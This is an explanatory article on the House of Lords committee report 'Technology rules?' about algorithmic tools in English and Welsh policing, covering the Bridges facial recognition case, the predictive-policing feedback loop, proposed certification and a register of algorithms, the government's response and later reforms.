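# The House of Lords report "Technology rules?" and its recommendations on algorithms in the justice system

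## The inquiry and the problems it found

The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee published *Technology rules? The advent of new technologies in the justice system* on 30 March 2022. The report covers the algorithmic tools that police forces and other public bodies use to apply the law in England and Wales. These tools are software that analyses data to produce a match, score, prediction or summary. The committee concluded that the law and public awareness had not kept up with the spread of such tools through policing. Its recommendations included a new statute, a national body and a compulsory register, but the government of the day rejected most of them.

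The House of Lords is the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Its select committees are small cross-party groups of members who investigate a subject, question people who know about it and publish their conclusions. They cannot make law, and ministers can refuse to follow their recommendations. The government has promised only to respond to most reports within two months, as the committee notes on its page *Reports, special reports and government responses*.

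### The inquiry

The committee was one of five that the Lords added in the 2021–22 session, according to UK Parliament's *Review of House of Lords investigative and scrutiny committee activity in 2021-22*, and "Technology rules?" was its first formal report. Its chair, the Liberal Democrat Baroness Hamwee, later told the Lords in the debate on the report that the members had known little about the technology at the start and that after some tuition "we confessed ourselves terrified" (Hansard, *Technology Rules*, 2022).

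The committee chose the subject in May 2021, and the inquiry took ten months. According to *Technology rules?*, the committee sent a call for evidence to more than 300 interested parties on 22 July 2021, reviewed 55 written submissions and spoke to 20 witnesses. Marion Oswald, a legal scholar at Northumbria University, advised the members. The witnesses listed on the committee's *Upcoming events* page include an Oxford academic, the founder of a software company and two representatives of the Police and Crime Commissioners, the elected officials who hold local forces to account. Kit Malthouse, the policing minister, appeared on 12 January 2022. Hamwee said the inquiry dealt largely with policing because the evidence led there, though she thought the recommendations applied more widely.

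All the members agreed to the report, which adds some credibility because they included Conservatives such as Lord Hunt of Wirral and Baroness Sanderson, whose own party was in government and rejected it. But the evidence came only from people who chose to write in or agreed to appear, and the committee could not say how many tools were in use because no register of them existed.

### The tools

Most of the technologies the committee heard about fit three categories, which it took from written evidence by Miri Zilka, Adrian Weller and Detective Sergeant Laurence Cartwright. Data infrastructure stores, organises and searches information. Data analysis looks for patterns in that information. For example, Avon and Somerset Police have a program called Qlik Sense that lets an officer see that crime is rising and find out which offences account for the rise. Risk prediction uses past data to estimate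 whether a person will offend, or where and when crime is more likely.

Some of the examples are routine. Police in the east of England have a bot that runs procedural checks on vetting enquiries and passes the results to an officer, who decides. The Serious Fraud Office has used machine learning to pre-screen thousands of documents, and estimated that this saved up to two years. Machine learning software picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Other tools help decide whom the state investigates. The Home Office, for instance, uses an algorithm to flag possible sham marriages among marriage applications.

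Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool sorted people officers had arrested into high, medium or low risk of offending over the next two years. The extent of its use came out only through a freedom of information request. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* gives the period of use as 2016 to 2021. Fair Trials, which campaigns for a ban on such tools, objects that this one was designed to overestimate people's risk. According to the technology news site The Stack, Malthouse told the committee that the tool was a modern form of the local officer "knowing who the bad lads were".

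The Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Matrix after the riots of August 2011. It was a database of people whom the force linked to gangs, with a risk score for each. A review later removed more than a thousand people from it, The Justice Gap reported; Hamwee described them to the Lords as young black men. In November 2022, the force settled a legal challenge to the Matrix days before the court hearing. It conceded that the Matrix breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private and family life, but would not admit racial discrimination, according to Ffrench and Whitfield, who write from the claimants' side. The force said in a statement carried by Local Government Lawyer that the Matrix had been "an effective tool" but did not have the public's full confidence.

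### Forty-three buyers and thirty overseers

The committee found that the 43 local police forces in England and Wales could each commission or buy whatever technology they liked, and that tools had to meet "no minimum scientific or ethical standards" before officers used them. Baroness Primarolo, a Labour member, told the Lords that most forces worked in isolation and evaluated their tools as they went along, "if they do it at all", with the results closed to public scrutiny. A force that bought a poor product therefore had no reliable way to warn others. She also said that nobody could tell the committee whether these technologies made the public safer.

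In its press notice, *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights* (2022), the committee counted more than 30 public bodies, initiatives and programmes with some part in governing the tools. When Hamwee asked the police for a family tree of them, they told her it was "more like a family bush," she recalled in PoliticsHome.

The figure of "more than 30" is fair. The list that The Stack reproduced has exactly 30 entries, but one covers the ethics committees of several forces and another covers the National Police Chiefs' Council with its eleven co-ordination committees. The entries differ widely. The Information Commissioner's Office is a regulator with legal powers, the Royal Statistical Society is a learned society, and the Police Science, Technology, Analysis and Research fund is a source of funding. The list therefore doesn't show that thirty regulators oversee each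 force, but it does support a narrower complaint, that an officer thinking of buying a tool could not easily tell whose guidance to follow or who would step in if it went wrong.

### Believing the computer

The committee also worried that users defer to the machine's output. Hamwee recalled that, towards the end of the inquiry, one member told the others to look at the Post Office and at "what happens when you assume the computer is always right". Faults in the Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, made money appear to be missing from branches, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran those branches.

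In the Horizon cases, prosecutors relied on the computer's figures, and defendants could not examine the system to show that the figures were wrong. Although Horizon was neither a predictive tool nor a police tool, police software can put a defendant in the same position. David Spreadborough, a forensic analyst, told the committee that error correction in a CCTV system could artificially construct parts of a vehicle or a person without the court knowing.

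Lord Hope of Craighead, a retired judge who was not on the committee, told the Lords about an appeal he had once presided over. A jury had convicted a man on the evidence of an early facial recognition system, and problems with legal aid had left him without an expert to challenge it. The judges set the conviction aside. At the retrial the man had an expert, and the second jury also convicted him. The system may well have been right, but nobody could test it at the first trial. In a later debate, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *25 Lord Beamish debates involving the Ministry of Justice*, peers again cited Horizon, this time to support an amendment from Baroness Chakrabarti, who had sat on the committee. The amendment challenged the legal presumption that a computer was working properly.

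### How a forecast can confirm itself

Predictive policing means using past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Kent Police used one such product, PredPol, from 2013 to 2018 and then dropped it, according to Big Brother Watch's *Written evidence (NTL0037)*. The committee's main objection to forecasting where crime will happen, set out under the heading *Predictive policing*, builds on evidence from the civil liberties group Liberty. Police patrol the areas the tool picks out, so they detect a larger share of the crime there than elsewhere. The extra detections enter the data as extra crime, and the next forecast uses that data.

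In a hypothetical example, areas A and B each have 100 crimes a month, and a police force has 100 patrols to divide between them. Each patrol detects 0.5% of the crime in its area. If the force happens to start with 60 patrols in A and 40 in B, it records 30 crimes in A and 20 in B. A then appears to have 50% more crime than B, though both have the same amount.

The force now divides next month's patrols in proportion to recorded crime. A has 30 of the 50 recorded crimes, so it gets 60 patrols, and B gets 40. This produces the same records next month and every month after. More data cannot correct the mistake, because the difference in the records reflects only where the patrols went. If the force instead moves ten more patrols to the area that looks worse, the split becomes 70 and 30, the records become 35 and 15, and A appears to have more than twice as much crime as B.

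The proportional rule has a compact form:

next month's patrol ratio (A to B) = this month's patrol ratio × true crime ratio (A to B)

When A and B have equal crime, the multiplier is 1, so any starting split of patrols persists, even an arbitrary one. A small real difference in crime compounds with each round. If A actually had 110 crimes to B's 100 and the patrols began evenly divided, A would have about 72 of the 100 patrols after ten rounds, despite having only a tenth more crime.

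All this assumes that police learn of crime only by patrolling, but victims report burglaries and car thefts wherever the patrols are. The loop should therefore be strongest for offences such as drug possession, which tend to be discovered because an officer is present. The committee inferred the loop from witnesses' evidence and did not measure it in any English force. It also admitted that it lacked the information to draw firm conclusions about which crimes are policed most with algorithms. It did highlight the remark by Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, that nobody was building such tools to catch insider traders and that the plentiful data is "mostly about poor people".

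### The Bridges case

The courts had already ruled on one of these technologies by the time the committee began work. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by on camera with a police watchlist. South Wales Police used it about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, with watchlists of 400 to 800 people, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff who was not on a watchlist, was near the cameras twice, once on a shopping street and once outside a defence exhibition. He sued with Liberty's support and lost in September 2019, but won on three of his five grounds of appeal on 11 August 2020. In *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful* (2020), the barrister Hugh Tomlinson called it the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

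The main ground concerned Article 8, which allows the state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". South Wales Police relied on the Data Protection Act 2018, the government's Surveillance Camera Code of Practice and its own local policies. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal treated all three as parts of the legal framework but found that together they left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

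The judges did not hold that police needed an Act of Parliament about facial recognition. They discussed *Catt*, an earlier Supreme Court decision in which Lord Sumption held that the police have power at common law (law made through judges' decisions) to obtain and store information for keeping order and for preventing and detecting crime. But they did not accept that scanning a crowd was like taking photographs or using CCTV, because the technology was new, it processed sensitive data automatically, and nearly everyone it captured was of no interest to the police. These differences called for tighter rules, which better policies might supply, though the judges declined to draft any. They also found the use of the cameras proportionate, since the possible benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was small. A minister could therefore read the ruling as calling for changes to police policy,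 but a critic could answer that the force had been using the cameras for more than three years before any court found the rules inadequate.

Bridges also won on data protection, because the force's impact assessment assumed that its use of the cameras did not infringe Article 8, and the court had found that it did. His remaining successful ground concerned the public sector equality duty, under which public bodies must consider how their policies affect protected groups (section 149 of the Equality Act 2010). South Wales Police did not know whether the software misidentified women and people from ethnic minorities more often than others. *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2021), a set of slides by the Liberty lawyer Megan Goulding, explains that the manufacturer had withheld information that would have helped to settle this, and that nobody had tested the software properly. The judges noted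 that they had no clear evidence of bias in the software, but held that the force had breached the duty by failing to make reasonable enquiries of its own. A public authority cannot meet the duty by saying that it lacks evidence, and a supplier's wish for secrecy does not excuse it.

The ruling did not settle the wider question of whether police use of live facial recognition had a clear legal basis. In January 2024 the committee wrote to the Home Secretary, James Cleverly, that it still did not, according to New Zealand Security Magazine's *UK Lords Committee questions legality of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2024).

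### From the report to the debate

The UK Government's *Government Response to the Report "Technology rules?"* (2022) came out on 23 June 2022, twelve weeks after the report and more than three weeks past the usual two months. In a letter dated 6 July, Hamwee told the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, that the committee was "disheartened" by the reaction to conclusions it had meant to be constructive. Hamwee later told the Lords that this was the strongest word she felt she could courteously use.

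On 22 November 2022, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, hosted a workshop on the findings. The workshop appears in the committee's record of the inquiry, *New technologies and the application of the law*. The Lords debated the report on 28 November on a motion to "take note" of it, wording that does not commit the government to any action.

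## A statute, a national body and certification before use

The committee's largest proposal was that no police force should use an algorithmic tool until a new national body had confirmed that the tool met minimum standards. The committee wanted the body to have a statutory basis, which would first require a new law.

### Principles, regulations and guidance

The committee wanted an Act of Parliament that contained only general principles. Ministers would set minimum standards in regulations, and national guidance would explain to officers how to apply them. *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies* (2022), a summary from the Society for Computers and Law, adds that the committee wanted a "one-stop shop" bringing together the legislation, the guidance and practical user guides. The government had already endorsed principles for AI, and the committee asked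 it to say how it would put them into statute.

This arrangement was partly a response to the complaint that legislation cannot keep pace with technology. Ministers can replace a regulation on the testing of facial recognition, for example, without asking Parliament to amend the Act. However, regulations receive weaker scrutiny, because Parliament can usually approve or reject them but cannot amend them. According to Hansard, Hamwee acknowledged the "procedural drawbacks" when she told the Lords that the committee had chosen regulations anyway.

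Baroness Chakrabarti wanted Parliament to pass a law for AI modelled on the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, but before a scandal rather than after one. Parliament passed the 1984 Act a few years after the Brixton riots and Lord Scarman's report on them, to put police powers such as search and arrest into a single framework. Later governments have amended the Act and updated its codes as new technologies appeared, but its basic principles remain.

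She had put the idea to Malthouse, the policing minister, when he gave evidence. The Justice and Home Affairs Committee's transcript shows that their views were closer than the later refusal suggests. Malthouse agreed that Parliament should set broad principles, and said his party's manifesto had promised a satisfactory framework for police technology. But he thought a "web of legislation" already supplied those principles, citing the Data Protection Act, the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and the 1984 Act. He compared this to the use of force, where the law sets principles and officers judge how far to go.

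The Acts Malthouse named do apply to algorithmic tools, as the Bridges case had shown, but none sets a maximum error rate for facial recognition systems or requires an outside body to test a crime forecasting tool before a force buys it. An Act of general principles would not do so either. Its practical value would come mainly from the regulations ministers could make under it, so his reply did not address the more important half of the proposal.

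### Who answers for a failure

The committee found no clear line of accountability when a tool failed or an officer misused it, so people who were harmed had no satisfactory way to get redress. It asked the government to appoint a taskforce to consult the people affected and write guidance that would make the lines of accountability consistent across England and Wales. Who is accountable might depend on the circumstances, such as whether a supplier sold faulty software or an officer ignored a warning on the screen.

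Malthouse answered that the chief constable decides and is accountable to the Police and Crime Commissioner. The government's formal response agreed, and Computer Weekly's *Government rejects Lords police tech inquiry recommendations* quotes it as saying that policing therefore needed no further central guidance on accountability. Lord Hunt, a Conservative member of the committee, told the Lords that commissioners lacked the expertise to oversee fast-moving technology and, given the low turnout at some of their elections, also lacked the authority. The government's argument is now much weaker, because in November 2025 a Labour government announced that it would abolish the commissioners in 2028.

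In the Lords debate, the Home Office minister Lord Sharpe of Epsom said that a crime would go to the criminal courts, a data breach to a regulator, and poor performance to whoever managed the contract. Depending on the grievance, a member of the public could complain to the police inspectorate, the police complaints body, the Equality and Human Rights Commission or the Information Commissioner. Hamwee replied that his list confirmed the committee's point about institutional confusion. A person wrongly flagged by a tool may not know whether the cause was bias, bad data or a careless officer, and would need to know before choosing among these bodies.

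### The national body

The new body would be independent, be established in statute and have its own budget, according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*. It would set minimum scientific standards, certify tools against them and audit their use. Baroness Ludford, a Liberal Democrat who was not on the committee, quoted its formula, "evaluate centrally, procure locally", under which each force would still choose what to buy.

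A statute and a separate budget would protect the national body from the Home Office, the department that most wants police to adopt new technology. The Home Office pays for some of the tools, and Malthouse described the government's enthusiasm for new technology as "enormous". An adviser inside the department could lose funding or influence after an unwelcome finding. Ministers would find it harder to overrule a statutory body quietly, although they could still cut its budget or appoint a compliant chair.

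The committee also asked the government to review and consolidate the many oversight bodies. Malthouse agreed that these bodies had accumulated over time, and that no government had gone back to ask what structure it would have built from scratch. He noted that the government had already given the posts of biometrics commissioner and surveillance camera commissioner to the same person. Sharpe later promised more simplification through the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, but the bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

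The committee recommended more than a "single national body". SCL records a separate recommendation that the government continue its work on a national data ethics body, which would scrutinise the deployment of new technologies and have its own independence, resources and statutory basis. One national body could therefore have assessed whether a police force's tool worked, and another whether using it was right. Malthouse saw no need for the ethics body because he thought Parliament already decided the moral framework, and asked, "are we not the national ethics committee?" Hamwee took this for a throwaway line and doubted that Parliament was qualified.

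### How a tool would get its certificate

Suppose a police force wants to use live facial recognition in a shopping street to look for people wanted for violent offences. Under the committee's scheme, the national body would already have drawn up minimum standards, and ministers would have put them into regulations. Hamwee said the standards would cover matters such as reliability, validity and accuracy in the context where police use the tool. One standard might, for example, limit the rate of false alerts and require separate figures for women, men and each ethnic group.

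The body then evaluates the system against the standards. If it refuses a certificate, no force may deploy the system. If it grants one, a force can buy the system, buy another certified product or decide that it needs neither.

The certificate covers the product, and the police force remains responsible for how it uses that product. Before each deployment, officers must still judge whether scanning a particular street is necessary and whether the likely benefit justifies the intrusion on everyone who walks past. A system accurate enough to find a violent offender can also find someone with an unpaid fine, but only the search for the violent offender may justify scanning a crowd.

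According to Computer Weekly's *Overhaul of UK police tech needed to prevent abuse*, the body would regularly audit how police use a system after they buy it. Forces that already have such a system could keep it during a transition period, after which it would have to pass the same test as a new one. This requirement extends the scheme to the existing tools that had alarmed the committee.

Ministers would keep some control, because the body's standards would have no legal force until ministers made regulations. A Home Secretary who thought a limit on false alerts was too strict could decline to make the regulation. The scheme would also have to specify whether a software update counts as a new tool, since suppliers can change an algorithm's behaviour without changing the product's name.

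### Moratoria through refusal

According to SCL, the government would set out the circumstances in which it was willing to impose a moratorium (a temporary ban), and when those circumstances arose, the proposed body could refuse to certify a new tool. *Overhaul of UK police tech needed to prevent abuse* describes the body's role more broadly as "the power to implement moratoria", which makes the body sound able to suspend any technology on its own initiative.

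If the government announced a halt to tools marketed as reading emotions from faces until independent research supported them, the body would refuse to certify them and police forces could not use them. Forces already using such tools could continue until the transition period ended. The committee did not ask for a moratorium on live facial recognition. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who wanted one, noted in the debate that the committee had "stopped short" of that.

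When Hamwee asked Malthouse about banning uncertified tools, he said he would need to think about it but feared that forces would ask him for permission every day. The formal response likewise objected that "ministerial sign off" and moratoria would use up resources and delay new equipment. The committee had proposed that an independent body make these decisions, so the burden on ministers would have been small. The objection about delay is stronger, because every new tool, even a harmless one, would have to wait for its certificate.

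### Can the courts do the testing?

Malthouse suggested that algorithmic tools could be tested in court rather than before use. He recalled that motorists used to bring experts to court to dispute the calibration of early Gatso speed cameras and the placing of the white lines on the road. He expected similar challenges to algorithmic tools, and thought that a defendant's right to test the technology would override a supplier's commercial secrecy.

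He also cited the Forensic Science Regulator, who sets quality standards for forensic work in criminal cases. Parliament had recently made the post statutory so that courts could measure evidence against the regulator's code. This precedent supports the committee's case at least as much as the minister's. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 also lets the regulator order a provider to stop work that puts the course of justice at substantial risk. Parliament had therefore already accepted, for laboratories, that judges need a standard and that somebody should be able to intervene before a trial. But the regulator's remit is evidence, and a forecast used only to decide where officers patrol may never become evidence.

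Hamwee replied that an issue reaches a court only if someone has the determination and the money to take it there, and that a judgment about one case is not a systematic evaluation of a tool. Malthouse's best example of success supports her point. In Operation Orochi, police in London used mobile phone data to link anonymous "burner" phones to the people running drug lines into smaller towns. He said that police had arrested more than 7,400 people and that over 90% of those who came to court pleaded guilty, often on the telephone evidence alone. "I do not think I need an academic evaluation," he added. The pleas suggest that the evidence was strong, but they also mean that in most of these cases no expert tested the method in front of a judge, so the safeguard Malthouse relied on was rarely used.

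Baroness Primarolo pressed Malthouse on this, saying that if the government did not know whether the tools worked, it did not know whether it was "putting innocent people into prison". He replied "Exactly. Well, yes", and went back to discussing the courts.

### Innovation and cost

Malthouse did not oppose certification in general. Speed cameras came to him for approval, new weapons also needed permission, and government scientists at Porton Down tested equipment before forces bought it. He thought chief constables should be free to experiment with a technology at first, with guidelines emerging later and certification following once the technology had matured. "We have to allow them to fail," he told the committee, just after describing a software system in Greater Manchester that had become "a terrible problem and a headache".

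The committee would have reversed this order. Whether that is better depends largely on who is harmed when a tool fails early on. When a force buys bad office software, it wastes its own money and time. A bad risk score can lead to the detention of a suspect who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Sharpe argued that bans were proportionate for equipment that could kill or injure, and that the tools in the committee's report did not carry the same level of risk. They do carry less risk of physical injury, but they could contribute to a wrongful conviction, which is also a grave harm.

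A sensible scheme could have given Malthouse some of what he wanted. The regulations could have set lighter standards for a bot that checks whether an officer has filled in a form correctly, since it hardly needs months of laboratory work. Forces could also have run supervised trials before certification, with nobody arrested because of the results. The committee's rule that no tool be deployed without a certificate is too broad unless the regulations make such distinctions.

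The government wrote that certification could be "prohibitively costly". Baroness Sanderson, who had worked at the Home Office, accepted that the proposals would cost money. But forces also spend money when they each evaluate the same product, and the committee had found that they lacked the resources and expertise to do it well. The government's preferred example of success, the Child Abuse Image Database, was a central project. It lets investigators review a collection of 10,000 images in an hour, a task that used to take up to three days. Sanderson pointed out that the Home Office had helped to develop the database, piloted it and then launched it across all forces, which is very different from how police usually acquire software.

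Primarolo compared the proposed body with two existing ones and asked why the justice system could not have something similar. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges the efficacy of drugs for the health service, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority weighs what medicine can do against what is ethically acceptable. The fertility authority is the better comparison, because it licenses clinics and can refuse them a licence. NICE mostly advises the health service on whether a treatment is worth using and paying for, while a different regulator decides whether a medicine may go on sale. Both examples are still evidence against the claim that a field can be too technical or too fast-moving for a specialist body to oversee.

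### False confidence and the facial recognition tests

The government's best objection was that a certificate can make people trust a tool too much. Sharpe warned that suppliers might game the tests and that police forces might use the result to avoid responsibility. Hamwee herself gave an example that supports his position. Someone at the Alan Turing Institute workshop had cited thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects around 1960, to show that the test must be the right one, because a manufacturer that has passed a poor test will use the pass as its defence.

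The same facial recognition software, for example, can perform well or badly depending on a threshold that the user chooses. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a possible match when the score exceeds the threshold. With a low threshold, it finds more of the people police are looking for but also produces more false matches.

In December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, released results on the algorithm that police were using to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database still returned a match. At a low threshold, the rates were as follows.

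| Person searched for | False positive rate | False matches in 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

At this setting, searches for Black people were more than 130 times as likely as searches for white people to produce a false match, and almost one in ten searches for Black women produced one. An overall average would have hidden most of this. A match is only a lead that an officer should check before acting, but each false match can bring an innocent person to the attention of the police.

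Raising the threshold greatly reduces the disparity, and police leaders ordered forces to raise it. They reversed the order after forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%, according to documents that the Guardian and Liberty Investigations reported in December 2025. Those percentages include both correct and false matches, so they do not show how many correct matches were lost at the higher threshold.

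The laboratory had found a similar pattern in 2023, when it tested the different software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use for live facial recognition. At a threshold of 0.6 or above, it found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups, but at lower thresholds Black people set off more false alerts. False alerts also rose with the size of the watchlist. At 0.6, the system wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 faces, and about one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000, because it compared each passer-by with ten times as many faces. Sharpe told the Lords in 2022 that this software showed "almost indetectable bias", without mentioning the threshold or the watchlist.

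A certificate that read only "this product is accurate" would therefore create the false confidence that the government feared. A useful certificate would list the software version, the lowest permitted threshold, the largest permitted watchlist or database, and the error rate for each group under those conditions. A force that set a lower threshold would be using an uncertified tool. The results are also evidence against keeping the existing arrangements. Measuring the disparity required a specialist laboratory, and once police leaders knew of it, they could still return to the lower setting because no outside body had to approve the change.

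### What has come since

In its January 2024 letter to the Home Secretary, the committee also asked for legislation on live facial recognition. This request was narrower than the one in 2022 because it left out crime forecasts, risk scores and most other tools.

Labour took office in July 2024. Lord Ponsonby, who spoke for the party in the 2022 debate, had said that he agreed with the committee's recommendations "wholeheartedly". On 4 December 2025, the Home Office opened a ten-week consultation on a legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies, including a proposal for a new regulator. The previous government had insisted that existing law was enough, so by opening the consultation the government conceded much of the committee's case. The proposal was again narrower than the 2022 design, because a biometrics regulator would have no authority over software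 that forecasts burglaries from crime records. Within biometrics, an independent regulator with powers over police forces would come close to the committee's model. To match it fully, the regulator would also need the power to refuse a system before its first use, because if it could only investigate afterwards, the public would be left to discover the faults.

PoliceAI, the national centre for AI in policing, has a much wider remit. The government announced it in a January 2026 white paper on police reform, along with more than £115 million over three years to develop, test and roll out AI tools across the 43 forces. The centre launched on 10 June 2026. Shared testing addresses the committee's complaint about forces working in isolation.

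Unlike the body the committee proposed in 2022, PoliceAI both tests tools and helps to develop them. The committee wanted the body that judged tools to have no stake in their success. PoliceAI is part of a programme to get AI into use, which gives it a reason to favour products it has helped to develop. Its testers may resist that bias, and they will probably know far more about police work than an outside regulator would. But a critical test result protects the public only if forces have to act on it. Under the committee's scheme, the Act would have required a chief constable to stop using a tool once the national body had refused it a certificate.

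## The register of algorithms and the duty of candour

Certification would assure a chief constable that a tool met national standards, but someone it wrongly flagged might never learn that the police were using it. In 2022, public bodies had no general duty to disclose their algorithms. The committee found that without a central record it was "virtually impossible to find out where and how they are being used". Public Law Project's *ATRS joint letter* (2024) later quoted this passage in support of a legal duty to publish. The committee recommended a compulsory register and separately asked the government to consider how open the police should have to be.

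### From a voluntary form to a register

The government already had a suitable template, the Algorithmic Transparency Standard, in which a public body explains what a tool does and how staff use it. The first version was published in November 2021, and participation was voluntary. The committee wanted the standard to become mandatory and to cover all advanced algorithms used in the application of the law that had "direct or indirect implications for individuals", as AIhub's *New technologies in the justice system* (2022) records. SCL adds that missing entries would carry penalties and that the register should be easy to use. Entries would also give details of a tool's certification.

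Because the committee's wording includes "indirect" effects, the register would cover burglary forecasts as well as risk scores. A risk score directly affects the person it describes. A burglary forecast names nobody, but police use it to decide which streets to patrol, and people on those streets become more likely to be stopped. The register would also cover the Home Office's sham marriage algorithm, because the Home Office also applies the law. Legal Futures described a register of algorithms "used by the public sector", which is broader than what the committee proposed. The committee's register would not include software that plans refuse collections, for example.

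The word "advanced" is less useful. A spreadsheet that adds a point for each previous arrest can affect a suspect as much as a machine learning model can, and a police force that wanted to avoid the register could call its tool simple. The regulations would have been better with a definition based only on what the tool was used for.

Fining a police force for a missing entry takes money from the public that the register is meant to protect. Since the committee also wanted certification, the national body could instead have refused to certify any tool without an entry, which would have given the force a practical reason to complete one.

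### What an entry contains

A record under the standard has a short summary for the general public and a longer part for specialists. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI) lists five categories of information in the longer part. An entry for an imagined police tool that scores people in custody might read as follows, with a final row for the certification details the committee wanted.

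| Part of the record | Imagined entry |
|---|---|
| Public summary | Software helps custody sergeants decide whom to refer to a violence prevention programme. |
| Owner and responsibility | The head of custody is responsible for the tool. A named company supplies it. |
| Description and rationale | The tool estimates how likely a person is to commit a violent offence within a year. It replaces a paper checklist. |
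| Decision-making and human oversight | The sergeant sees the score and the main factors behind it, makes the decision and records the reasons. The person can ask for a review. |
| Technical specification and data | The supplier trained the model on 40,000 of the force's custody records. It uses age and previous arrests, but not postcode or ethnicity. |
| Risks, mitigations and impact assessments | Arrest records partly reflect where officers patrolled. The force checks error rates for each ethnic group every six months. |
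| Certificate | The national body has certified version 3.1 for referrals only. |

If an officer also used the score to argue against bail, the suspect's solicitor could look up the register entry, see that the certificate did not cover bail decisions, and raise the point at the hearing. Without the register, the solicitor might not know the score existed.

A police force should not publish tonight's patrol map or the names on a facial recognition watchlist, but it can explain how it produces the map, or who may go on the watchlist, without helping anyone to evade arrest. Most of the information the standard covers is of this second kind, although suppliers may object that it is commercially confidential.

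The register would also have helped the police. During the standard's pilot, Oswald, Chambers and colleagues interviewed people from UK policing and its technology suppliers about the risks and rewards of taking part. According to Hansard, Hamwee told the Lords that she saw a clear wish to use the standard to share information about what worked. A force considering the imagined tool above could call the head of custody named in the entry and ask how well it worked.

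### What the committee asked for on candour

Hamwee told the Lords that the committee had urged ministers to think about "what level of candour would be appropriate to require of police forces" when they use new technologies. The committee did not recommend a duty of candour as such. UK Parliament's press notice put the recommendation more strongly, and PoliticsHome's *AI can help fight crime*, an article about the committee's work a year later, described it as a call for "a duty of candour". The original wording implies that police should have to meet some level of candour but leaves ministers to choose it. Ministers could have accepted the recommendation while requiring little of police, for example by having each force publish a list of its tools.

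The phrase "duty of candour" comes from health care. The government introduced a statutory duty in England in 2014, after a public inquiry into the neglect of patients at Stafford Hospital. If a patient suffers serious harm through an incident in their care, the provider must tell them, explain what it knows and apologise. The duty is owed to patients and their families, as Counsel's *New police duty of candour* points out, and does not expressly extend to inquests.

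This model fits some police tools better than others. If a facial recognition system wrongly matches a woman to a suspect and officers stop her, the force knows who she is and can tell her what happened. If a force sends too many patrols to one estate because of a forecast, it may slightly affect hundreds of people without being able to tell which of them it would otherwise have left alone. For such tools, it makes more sense to inform the public as a whole.

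Others wanted more candour from the police for broader reasons. The Strategic Review of Policing, led by Sir Michael Barber for the Police Foundation, a think tank, made a similar call in March 2022, the month of the committee's report. In 2021, the panel that examined the unsolved murder of the private investigator Daniel Morgan had recommended a statutory duty of candour. It found that the Metropolitan Police had "placed its concern for its own reputation above the public interest" (quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Law Enforcement Agencies*, 2021).

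### Openness before and after harm

The Morgan panel was mainly concerned with police who obstruct an investigation after something has gone wrong, while the committee was concerned with tools that the public does not know about. Both are questions of candour, but a law that addressed one might not address the other.

Suppose a tool rates a man in custody as at low risk of self-harm, and he dies that night. A duty of candour to the inquest would oblige the police force to disclose his score, the tool's settings and any internal warnings about its reliability. A register would probably contain none of this. But the inquest happens only after someone has died, and perhaps after the tool has misjudged many other people. A register entry could have prompted a doctor or a charity to question the tool while it was new.

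The best-known campaign for a police duty of candour concerns how officials behave after a disaster. Ninety-seven Liverpool supporters died as a result of the crush at Hillsborough football stadium in 1989, and police blamed the fans for police failures. Bereaved families have campaigned for a "Hillsborough Law". A campaign spokeswoman told the Jersey Evening Post that it would make public authorities and officials tell the truth and cooperate proactively with official investigations. The legal reform charity JUSTICE also supported a statutory duty, and its *When Things Go Wrong* cites an earlier bill that would have required officials to "make full disclosure of relevant documents, material and facts".

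The Conservative government took a smaller step. The College of Policing's *Policing will have a duty of candour* announced a code of practice that makes chief officers responsible for openness and candour within their forces. The government declined to give these pledges a legal basis through a Hillsborough Law, according to Police Professional's *Duty of candour for policing in response to report on Hillsborough tragedy*. A chief constable could read the code as encouragement to publish details of the force's algorithms, but the code does not create a register or set a penalty for omitting an algorithm.

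Labour introduced its version of the Hillsborough Law, the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, in September 2025. As introduced, the bill would create a legal duty of candour towards inquiries, inquests and certain other investigations. It has no separate rules for algorithms. If an inquiry examined a death or a miscarriage of justice in which an algorithmic tool had played a part, the duty would cover what officials knew about that tool. It would not require a police force to tell the public about its tools beforehand. The bill would also make public authorities adopt codes of ethical conduct, and a force could choose to promise such openness in its code. The bill therefore meets the Morgan panel's recommendation much more fully than the committee's.

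### Would compulsion narrow disclosure?

The government of 2022 feared that a legal duty would make the police less open. In the Lords, Baroness Ludford quoted a summary of this objection, which was that the police might limit their transparency to whatever the statute set out (Hansard). If the law listed ten facts that a force had to publish, the force's lawyers might advise it to publish only those ten, even where an enthusiastic officer would once have volunteered more.

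This can happen, but it is a reason to draft the duty well. Parliament could set the ten facts as a minimum and add a general duty to disclose anything else people need to understand the tool. The scale of Durham's risk tool emerged only through a freedom of information request, which suggests that forces were not already volunteering as much information as the objection assumes.

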